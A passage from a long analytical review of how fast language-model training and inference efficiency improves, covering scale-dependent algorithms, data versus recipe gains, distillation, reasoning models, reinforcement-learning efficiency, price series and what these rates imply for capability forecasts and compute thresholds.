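The table fits Sanderson and colleagues' two categories poorly, though they read it as support for them. In the larger model, the "dependent" techniques became less harmful but still not useful, and the combined gain from the "independent" ones fell by half. Every multiplier moved toward 1. One possible reason is that the larger model was trained for 50,000 steps, far short of the roughly 600,000 it needs to converge, so the two sizes were at different stages of training. The table also lists a multiplier below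 1 for sparse attention in the larger model, even though sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which by the paper's definition should give a multiplier of at least 1.

Multi-query attention is also a poor test case, because it mainly helps with running models rather than training them. It made text generation 12 times faster in the original experiments, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits it with making long inputs practical.

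Mixture-of-experts provides better evidence. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies of how the gain from mixture-of-experts changes with compute. One estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at only 10^20 FLOP, but both find that the gain keeps growing. If 7x is right, using it in place of the assumed 2x would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total to nearly 12,000x, within a factor of two of Ho and colleagues' 22,000x. Progress relative to dense transformers would also no longer be zero, so the example of reference dependence would no longer hold.

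Some gains shrink or even reverse as training runs get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, claims that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A change like this would improve results in a small experiment but hurt a frontier model.

There is only suggestive evidence that gains in post-training grow with scale. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought cites studies in which small models level off far below large ones. It thinks such methods probably depend strongly on scale, but knows of no published curve that shows this. Epoch AI's survey mentions one study in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve.

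### Does it take large runs to find large gains?

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, connects scale dependence to whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips. His summary of the finding is roughly that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. He is a co-author of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, and his essay rests only on the same case studies and small experiments.

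The two best-documented gains differ in how easily they can be detected in small runs. On the fitted curves, the transformer is already 6x ahead at 10^15 FLOP, and a few small runs of different sizes are enough to show that its lead grows with scale. The benefit of the Chinchilla split is barely noticeable below 10^20 FLOP. Large runs are also needed to rule out ideas that fail at scale. Epoch AI's survey quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

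Forethought argues nearly the opposite for a world in which compute keeps growing. Larger budgets would make algorithmic improvements easier to recognise, with less skill. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might still beat an LSTM by 100x, compared with 1,000x for a good one, and researchers could hardly miss it. Forethought concludes that holding back algorithms while training runs continue to grow would probably fail.

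### Small developers

Gundlach and colleagues argue that large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones. They estimate that the total gain for a training run of 10^16 FLOP could be as low as 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years.

However, 10^16 FLOP is a tiny experiment. On the extrapolated curve, a company that trains a modest model with 10^21 FLOP already gets a gain of about 1,300x. Its larger rivals gained more by switching from LSTMs to transformers, but all of these companies use transformers now. Compared with a dense transformer, the larger rivals have no extra advantage unless a newer method also helps more at larger scale, as mixture-of-experts may.

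Small developers also benefit from work that others have done at scale. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a catch-up rate of 16x to 60x a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that software progress does little for small developers. However, the models it covers are far larger than those in the scaling experiments, and some may have been trained on the outputs of larger models.

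### If compute stopped growing

Forethought uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how much of the past gain depended on growth in compute. As compute grew between 2017 and 2025, the multiplier rose 21,400x, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the multiplier would have risen 155x, doubling about every 13 months.

Most of the 155x still comes from the switch to transformers. Without it, newer components (1.33x) and mixture-of-experts (2x) give a gain of about 2.7x in eight years, or one doubling every five and a half years. That figure excludes better data and post-training, so it is a lower bound, probably a very low one, on progress at fixed compute.

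These numbers matter for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a draft treaty that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year. At that rate, five years of research would make a capped run as good as one 243 times larger. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, the factor would be about 25. If most gains depend on growing compute, a cap would work better than its designers expect and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

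Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple model in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Any further gain from better algorithms would then require more chips. A self-improving AI system would face the same limit, which is why scale dependence comes up in the later debate about accelerating progress.

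In the model, new algorithms can't help at the existing scale, an assumption that the LSTM experiments don't establish. Holding compute fixed stops developers from gaining more from an algorithm they have already adopted whose advantage grows with scale, but they could still find another. A new architecture that was as large an improvement as the transformer would bring its full multiplier immediately, even at the fixed budget. Forethought therefore thinks that scale dependence could either lower or raise a forecast of progress under constant compute. It lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, but it also makes the past a worse guide, because methods that work only at today's budgets may be more or less plentiful than the earlier ones.

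Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If run sizes were frozen for a long time, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic labs already do.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives this idea some support. It started from a transformer trained with roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and within two years contestants had cut the training time by about 31x, almost entirely by reducing the number of operations. That gain, at a scale well below the frontier, is far larger than the 1.33x that Gundlach and colleagues measured for newer components. But the contestants were tuning for a single target and borrowed many of their ideas from research on larger models, and there might be fewer such ideas to borrow if compute stopped growing everywhere.

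## How much comes from data and post-training?

The scaling experiments and the NanoGPT speedrun both held the training data fixed, so neither shows how much software progress comes from better text. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at 3x at most, based on other researchers' work. They cite a September 2026 experiment by Patel and Han as a sign that newer datasets could matter more.

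### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published recipe for training a language model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model whose developers also released its data and code. The text collections start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, which comes from scrapes of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

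Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and data from scratch on five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination they:

1. tried several model sizes at each budget and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection;
2. scored the model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice;
3. drew a curve of score against compute;
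4. found the smallest budget that matched the 2019 reference score, and divided the reference's compute by it.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0x | 1.51x (1.45–1.57x) |
| Recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x (1.19–1.29x) |
| Both, measured together | about 15x | 1.57x (1.49–1.65x) |
| Product of the separate gains | 44x | 1.88x |

The ranges are plus or minus one standard deviation. The last row and the 15x figure are conversions. Patel and Han conclude that data contributed 3.24 times as much as the recipes, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7.

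### Are the two gains independent?

The measured joint gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains from data and recipes. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26x over six years, while the high end of the joint range is 20x. Yet Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent.

They base this on a different calculation. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and found that adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. Because this result is about benchmark points at one budget, it justifies multiplying compute multipliers together only if each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, whatever the recipe and data.

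The two results can both be true if new recipes help less in smaller runs. With a 3.7x gain, the new recipe matches the reference score at about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The 2025 recipe and data together match it at about 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP, where the recipe may help less. The 88% is also consistent with real interference, since data probably accounts for most of that figure and each cell of the grid is a single training run.

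Because the gains from data and the training recipe overlap, data's share depends on which change comes first. If a developer switches to the new data first, data accounts for 12x of the 15x gain, or 92% on a log scale. If the new recipe comes first, it accounts for 3.7x and data adds another 4x, or 52%. Data contributes more than half either way, but the experiment isn't precise enough to support the 3.24 ratio.

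### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han chose recipes they considered representative of each year, not the best ones. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun gained far more than 3.7x at a similar scale without changing the data, though part of that gain is specific to the contest.

Tuning adds more uncertainty. The researchers searched for good learning rates at a few sizes and extrapolated to the rest, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published suitable settings for small models. The researchers expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars. They also gave every model the same tokenizer and context length, so their results exclude gains from better tokenizers and from handling long texts.

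The largest run in the scaling studies was about a thousandth the size of the 2023 frontier runs. Patel and Han think many new recipes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing unstable training or memory shortages. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for poor text.

An earlier experiment on models that match images with captions supports the second point. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) started from a pool of 128 million samples and found that, with enough compute for 32 million training samples, keeping only the top 10–20% of the pool worked best.

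However, a small, select dataset soon runs out. At the study's largest budget of 640 million samples, a model trained on the best 10% of the data would see each item 50 times, and repeated text quickly loses its value. Large developers face the same tradeoff between data quality and repetition, since they often overtrain their models.

The effect of dataset size works in the other direction. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText was just large enough. At 10^21 FLOP, a developer would have to repeat the dataset about six times. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of newer datasets' higher quality, but almost none of the benefit of their larger size.

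### Other estimates of the gain from data

Beren Millidge made the case for data a year earlier, in August 2025, and Epoch AI's survey calls his argument the best one for this view. He wrote that few algorithmic changes of recent years had a massive effect, apart from reinforcement learning, which depends on good data. Meanwhile, developers replaced largely uncurated web text with text aimed at the tasks they care about, much of it written by AI models or paid experts. He estimated that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion.

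Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 and performs far better. The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 also trained on more text and therefore used more compute for a given model size. Millidge said he was arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed testing old and new recipes on old and new data at equal compute. Patel and Han ran an experiment close to that test, and the result agrees with his prediction.

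*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar split by guesswork. It divides nanochat's 600x cost reduction relative to GPT-2 into 8x from better data, 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from engineering. The author chose the factors to multiply to 600x, so they are at most a plausibility check.

Gundlach and colleagues take lower estimates from the literature. In a large comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, researchers found that most of the older web datasets were within 3x of one another in efficiency, but they claimed 10x for their own new dataset, DCLM-Baseline. A 3x limit therefore fits the older datasets better than the heavily filtered ones that followed, and Patel and Han's 12x estimate includes the newer kind.

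Companies rarely break down their efficiency gains by source. Based on a scaling law fitted to small models, Meta reported that its Muse Spark model needs less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick needed to reach the same capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the gain came from nine months of work on architecture, optimization and data curation. The gain may also be large partly because Llama 4 Maverick was inefficient.

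### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

Training a model on textbooks instead of random web pages may make it better at answering exam questions but no better, or even worse, at predicting ordinary web pages. A study based on loss would then find little or no gain from the new data, while a study based on exam scores would find a large one.

*I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, a forum comment on the scaling experiments, makes this objection. The experiments left a small unexplained gap that data might account for, so data's contribution seems limited. But the experiments and Ho and colleagues' historical estimate both measure loss, so neither captures much of the benefit from data that mainly improves performance on tasks.

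Patel and Han's results contain two examples of the disagreement. At 10^19 FLOP, the recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored worse on OLMES than GPT-2's but had a lower loss on one of the text collections. Models trained on the Pile also did much worse on the benchmarks than those trained on OpenWebText, an earlier dataset. The Pile's patents, legal opinions and computer code may be of little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The order could easily be different on a coding benchmark.

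Benchmark studies therefore count the full improvement in test scores that comes from data as an efficiency gain, whether or not the models get better at anything else. Millidge expected Llama 2 to beat Qwen3 on subjects nobody measures, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Text that improves coding saves compute for a developer who wants a good coding model, but it may not save the same amount on other tasks.

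### Savings that depend on an earlier model

Distillation and synthetic data (training text that a model writes or rewrites) can reduce the compute needed to train a new model by relying on an older one.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of its training compute. That looks like a gain of about 33x. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. If training without a teacher takes U, the teacher takes T, each student takes S, and n students share the teacher, the multiplier is

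U / (S + T/n)

For BERT, with U and T both set to 1 and S to 0.03, the formula gives 0.97x for one student and 7.7x for ten. It approaches 33x only when very many students share one teacher. The formula leaves out the compute needed to generate the teacher's outputs.

The right figure depends on whose progress is being measured. Distillation speeds up catch-up progress because a small company that can use someone else's model for free gets the full 33x, but the developer of the largest model gets no such saving. Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the fast measured progress, since some studies found very high rates even after attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

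Training on synthetic data can sometimes make a model better than the one that produced the data. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the developers trained on the correct ones. The process used about 0.04% as much compute as the original training. Developers can also let a model think at length and then train another to reach the same answer quickly. In both cases, the developer uses compute to produce good answers and then trains the next model on them.

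The compute spent on data often goes uncounted. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) cites several projects in which better data cut training compute roughly 6–8x, and argues for moving most of the development budget to data work. If a developer who had been spending the whole budget on the final training run followed the title's advice, that run would shrink to a fifth of its former size. If performance stayed the same, a study that counted only the final run would report a 5x efficiency gain, even though total compute use hadn't changed.

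### Post-training before reasoning models

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey is the broadest early attempt to express post-training gains as training compute. It relies on published scores and includes no new experiments. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was at least 20x.

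| Technique | Equivalent gain in training compute | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x on one set of language tasks, less on others | None | 5–50x |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Toolformer | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1x |
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13x on answering questions | 0.01% | 1x |
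| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26x on mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Training on carefully cleaned science text | About 5x on science, over 67x on mathematics | 10% | 1x |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1x |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance on their target tasks as much as using over 5x more training compute would, and many were worth more than 20x. These figures can't be added to a yearly rate of efficiency gains, because more pre-training helps with nearly everything, while a technique such as giving the model a calculator helps with arithmetic but not translation. Several techniques also save training compute by using far more compute each time the model runs. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how large the total gain would be if a developer combined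 the techniques, or how the gains would change with larger models.

### The step to reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, combined several of these ideas. OpenAI fine-tuned it on worked reasoning and used reinforcement learning to improve how it reasons. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg published *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* with Epoch AI, estimating how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, used it to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, and divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

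On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated gain was about 9x. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a central estimate of around 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

The gain came with much higher running costs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10–20x, for a total of 20–60 times as many. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain, on a log scale, to training and half to the longer thinking. If the total gain were 10x, training and longer thinking would each contribute a factor of about 3.

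The estimates are highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which older model each reasoning model was built from. The method can also understate the gain, because it attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, when better algorithms also contributed.

The benefit varies widely between tasks. About 10% of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Mathematics gained a lot, while creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken gained little. A program can easily check a mathematical answer, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal.

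### How efficient is reinforcement learning becoming?

Compute for reinforcement learning has grown quickly, but that growth is not itself an efficiency gain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A tenfold increase from DeepSeek's level would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pre-training compute, and a second tenfold increase would bring it to almost four times pre-training compute.

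To separate better methods from larger budgets, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning runs, mostly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to the compute used, C:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, tripling compute from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50% to 75%, and tripling it again raises the share to 90%.

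If two methods differ only in C_mid, the ratio of their C_mid values is an ordinary compute multiplier. But some changes raise the ceiling, A. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Without that change, no amount of compute would get the model to solve, say, 55% of the problems, so the improvement has no finite multiplier at that level. Other changes, such as keeping the chips busy while the model generates answers, mainly helped the model reach the ceiling sooner.

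The ranking of methods can also reverse as the compute budget grows. Khatri and colleagues could often predict the later part of a run from its beginning. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such predictions were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and that they were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. It also notes that most runs end long before it is clear where performance will level off.

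A few developers now publish costs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives $2.6 million for reinforcement learning on the larger model, whose score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Generating attempts took 43.8% of the compute, training on them 43.5% and grading them 12.7%. Cheaper inference therefore makes this kind of training cheaper, and halving the cost of generating attempts would cut the cost of the whole run by 22%, a gain of 1.28x.

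*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), a study of models for robots, argues that a single compute total doesn't show how a developer divided compute between attempts, updates and feedback. This breakdown matters when comparing methods, because two runs with the same total may divide it quite differently.

The gain from a training method also depends on the starting model. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), reinforcement learning raised scores on three coding benchmarks by only 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points, less than the earlier training on worked solutions had. The developers suggest that the model was already strong and could learn only from problems it solved some of the time. The same algorithm might have raised a weaker model's scores much more.

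None of these results gives a yearly rate. Calculating one would require comparing the cost of reaching the same score with last year's method and with this year's, starting from the same model. AI companies can run this comparison internally, but outsiders can't yet tell whether reinforcement learning is becoming 2x or 20x more efficient each year. Forethought also notes that reinforcement learning may be valuable mainly for how well it carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

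## How do efficiency gains become capability gains?

Better software makes each unit of training compute count for more. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown argued that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and that a good model of AI progress should include both. In the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so the accounting is short:

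capability = k × ln(training compute × software efficiency) + constant

The logarithm of compute times software efficiency is the sum of their logarithms. So if compute grows by a factor g_C each year and software efficiency by a factor g_S, capability rises by k × (ln g_C + ln g_S) a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. If software improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. On a log scale, software accounts for 41% of that growth (ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10/2.71). If software improves 10x a year, effective compute grows 50x a year and software accounts for 59%.

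Compute grows through higher spending and cheaper computing. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year, which leaves about 1.4x for cheaper computing. If software efficiency grows 3x a year, higher spending accounts for 46% of the growth in effective compute, cheaper computing for 13% and software for 41%. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicts that compute will grow only 3.5x a year and gives a guess of 4.5x for software. Together, these would increase effective compute about 16x a year, with software accounting for 55% of the growth.

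### Dividing the credit

Ho and colleagues compare their 22,000x gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 with a rise in training compute of about a million times. Together, these increased effective compute about 22 billion times, with 58% of the growth coming from compute and 42% from algorithms on a log scale. The million is rounded up generously, since their assumption that compute doubled every six months gives about 260,000x over nine years. Using that figure would raise the algorithms' share to 44%.

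They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The fitted equation predicts a model's performance from its size, dataset and date. Starting from an older model, one can switch to the newer model's size, dataset and efficiency gains one at a time and record how much each change improves the prediction. These improvements depend on the order of the changes, so the Shapley value averages each factor's improvement over all possible orders.

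| From | To | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Ho and colleagues estimate that scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement in predicted performance between particular models, and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithms' share is smaller in later comparisons, which they attribute mainly to faster growth in compute, because they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. These Shapley shares measure predicted performance, so they need not match the 42% share of growth in effective compute.

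Both methods assume that compute and software contribute separately. If a method's advantage grows with scale, part of the gain requires both, and arithmetic alone can't determine how to divide the credit. In the scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows by about 1.9x a year from compute growth alone, if compute grows 5x a year. If a study measured an efficiency gain of 3x a year against an LSTM baseline, only about 1.6x would come from new methods. Crediting the rest to compute would lower software's share from 41% to 17%.

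Software can also get too little credit. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2x increase in compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 45.7x, but add that this may be too low if the transformer also made it productive to use far more compute. In that case, some of the progress credited to more compute would have been impossible without better software. Crediting software with 41% of progress therefore doesn't mean that progress would continue at 41% of its pace if compute stopped growing.

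### Three uses for the same saving

A developer who finds a 2x efficiency improvement can train a stronger model on the same budget, train the same model for half the money, or put the savings into running models for longer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes the first two options with a pair of functions. An investment i buys compute b = f_h(i), and that compute produces performance p = f_a(b). Better hardware raises f_h and better software raises f_a. The developer can then raise p while holding i fixed, or reduce i while holding p fixed.

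Amodei expects companies to choose the stronger model, and adds that efficiency gains usually lead them to spend more on training because a more intelligent system is so valuable. Spending figures are consistent with this. With software improving 3x a year and computing getting 1.4x cheaper, a company could match last year's capability for less than a quarter of the cost, yet training bills have risen 3.5x a year. That doesn't prove that efficiency gains caused the extra spending, since investors might have paid for larger runs anyway.

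Fast software progress may also slow the growth of training compute. A training run that lasts many months misses the improvements researchers find along the way, so Redwood Research expects companies to prefer shorter runs when algorithms improve quickly. Longer runs have been one source of growth in training compute, so software progress and compute growth aren't fully independent, even when no method depends on scale.

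The third use has become more important with reasoning models. A model that costs less per token can write more tokens before it answers at the same price, so users may get better answers instead of lower bills.

### Why price is not efficiency

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, so several groups have used them to track how fast AI models get cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of the whole test. They used this measure because a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per answer. They then removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast cost fell at a given score.

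Costs fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 11.7x a year on practice problems for AIME, a mathematics contest. The estimate for a benchmark of software engineering tasks is 4.7x a year, but with only 13 data points, its 90% interval runs from 0.7x to 32x, so costs there may have risen.

To isolate software, the researchers made two corrections:

1. They kept only models with openly available weights. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to these, so competition should hold prices close to the cost of running them. The fall was then 4.6x on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on AIME.
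2. They divided by the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43.

Gundlach and colleagues get 3.2x a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x) and 3.3x on AIME (1.4x to 7.9x), which they round to 3x. These figures cover only the most cost-effective open models. With all open models included, the adjusted figures are 0.85x and 1.9x, so there was no measurable gain on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming at speed or other abilities instead.

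Newer price series disagree by more than these corrections can explain. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found in a September 2026 report, summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that the cost of a given level of performance across five benchmarks had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a fall of only about 40% a year, or 1.7x, between January 2025 and July 2026.

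| Series | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of reaching a fixed performance, since 2023 | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, most cost-effective models | 5–12x |
| Amodei's example | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10x in 15 months | 6.3x |
| Zhu | List price per token, all models, adjusted for capability | 1.7x |
| Zhu, no adjustment for new models | Each existing model's own list price | 1.07x |

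The first and fourth rows differ largely because they measure different things. Emberson and Roodman's figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate option. Zhu fits a relation between price and capability across the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller versions of GPT-5 appeared. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

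Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell, but this doesn't refute the 13x figure. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the series covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

A seller can cut prices because a rival did, because chips got cheaper, or because it hopes to gain customers at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices dropped suddenly among closed models of middling ability but not among open models, which looks more like the result of competition than of engineering. Software progress can also fail to show up in prices if the seller keeps the savings as profit. Even a perfect measure of running costs would be a poor guide to training efficiency, since developers can overtrain a model to make it cheaper to run.

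Meanwhile, the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading model on their benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year. On GPQA Diamond, the most cost-effective models improved about half as fast when cost was held constant, but on AIME holding cost constant made little difference. In their hypothetical example, prices fall 10x but a slightly better score takes 100x more inference, so the best score costs 10x as much as before.

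### Recent models as a check

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 is clearly better, and outside estimates suggest it probably took less training compute, although OpenAI has published neither figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-4.5 a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. With the paper's average value of k, 0.168, this gap is equivalent to e^(0.56/0.168), or 28x more training compute. Using the separate k values of the three model families behind that average gives a range from 16x to about 106x. If GPT-5 did use less compute, software and longer thinking had to account for the whole gain and also offset the reduction in compute.

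The 28x gain in six months is not a sound basis for a yearly rate. GPT-5 thinks at length before it answers and GPT-4.5 does not, so extra inference accounts for part of the gain. Much of the improvement in methods also predates GPT-4.5. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in 2024, was already ahead of it with a score of 2.28. Redwood Research thinks that OpenAI probably hadn't applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively, because doing so is inconvenient on such a large model. The comparison shows that a developer can make a large advance without a larger training run, but it doesn't show how often such advances happen.

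GPT-4.5 fits the log relation better than its disappointing reputation suggests. Ten times more effective compute should add about 0.39 units. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above the original GPT-4 and 0.32 above GPT-4o, so a tenfold increase may have looked small to users.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of the same scale with different units, provides a longer record. Epoch AI reports that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Its scores for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released about 13 months apart, imply about 16 points a year. The accounting predicts a straight line if effective compute keeps growing by a constant factor. The line would also be straight if compute growth slowed and software or inference made up the difference.

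The trend on the original scale is weak evidence about the rate of software progress. Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If compute grows 5x a year and k is 0.168, the predicted improvement is 0.45 units with software progress of 3x a year and 0.66 with 10x, very close to the ends of that interval. The paper's own estimate of the improvement at fixed compute is about 0.3 units a year, but the values of k from the three families give a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

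A steady rise on a logarithmic scale can still mean fast change. The paper relates its scores to METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Each increase of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the 0.3 units that software alone adds each year would triple it annually. This relation explains 85% of the variation among the models that METR had tested by then.

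### The rate as an input to forecasts

Models that forecast AI capabilities need some figure for software progress. Gundlach and colleagues call it central to such models and cite the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *GATE* multiplies software efficiency by physical compute and makes the automation of work depend on the result. How far a forecast date moves with the rate is easiest to see in a simplified calculation with constant growth. Suppose that some capability needs a million times more effective compute than today's best models have. The waiting time in years is ln(1,000,000) divided by the sum of the two yearly log rates:

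| Software progress per year | Compute grows 5x a year | Compute grows 2x a year | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 3x | 5.1 | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| 10x | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 50x | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Efficiency gains of 10x a year rather than 3x bring forward the date a capability is reached by about a year and a half if compute is growing quickly, and by more than six years if compute is fixed. Nobody knows how much effective compute a given capability needs, and that uncertainty can matter just as much. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, each extra factor of ten in the effective compute needed adds about ten months.

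A forecaster can extrapolate capability directly, without dividing progress among its inputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this and projects a score of about 4.4 for October 2028, equivalent to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This method works only if the inputs together keep up their past pace. Redwood Research expects compute growth to slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factory capacity runs short, and the rate of software progress would then matter much more.

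The table leaves out feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Full forecasting models include it, so their forecast dates can respond to the starting rate quite differently than the table's do.

### Diffusion and compute thresholds

An efficiency gain that lets the leader build a stronger model also lets others match the leader's previous model with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. At 10x a year, it would take 100.

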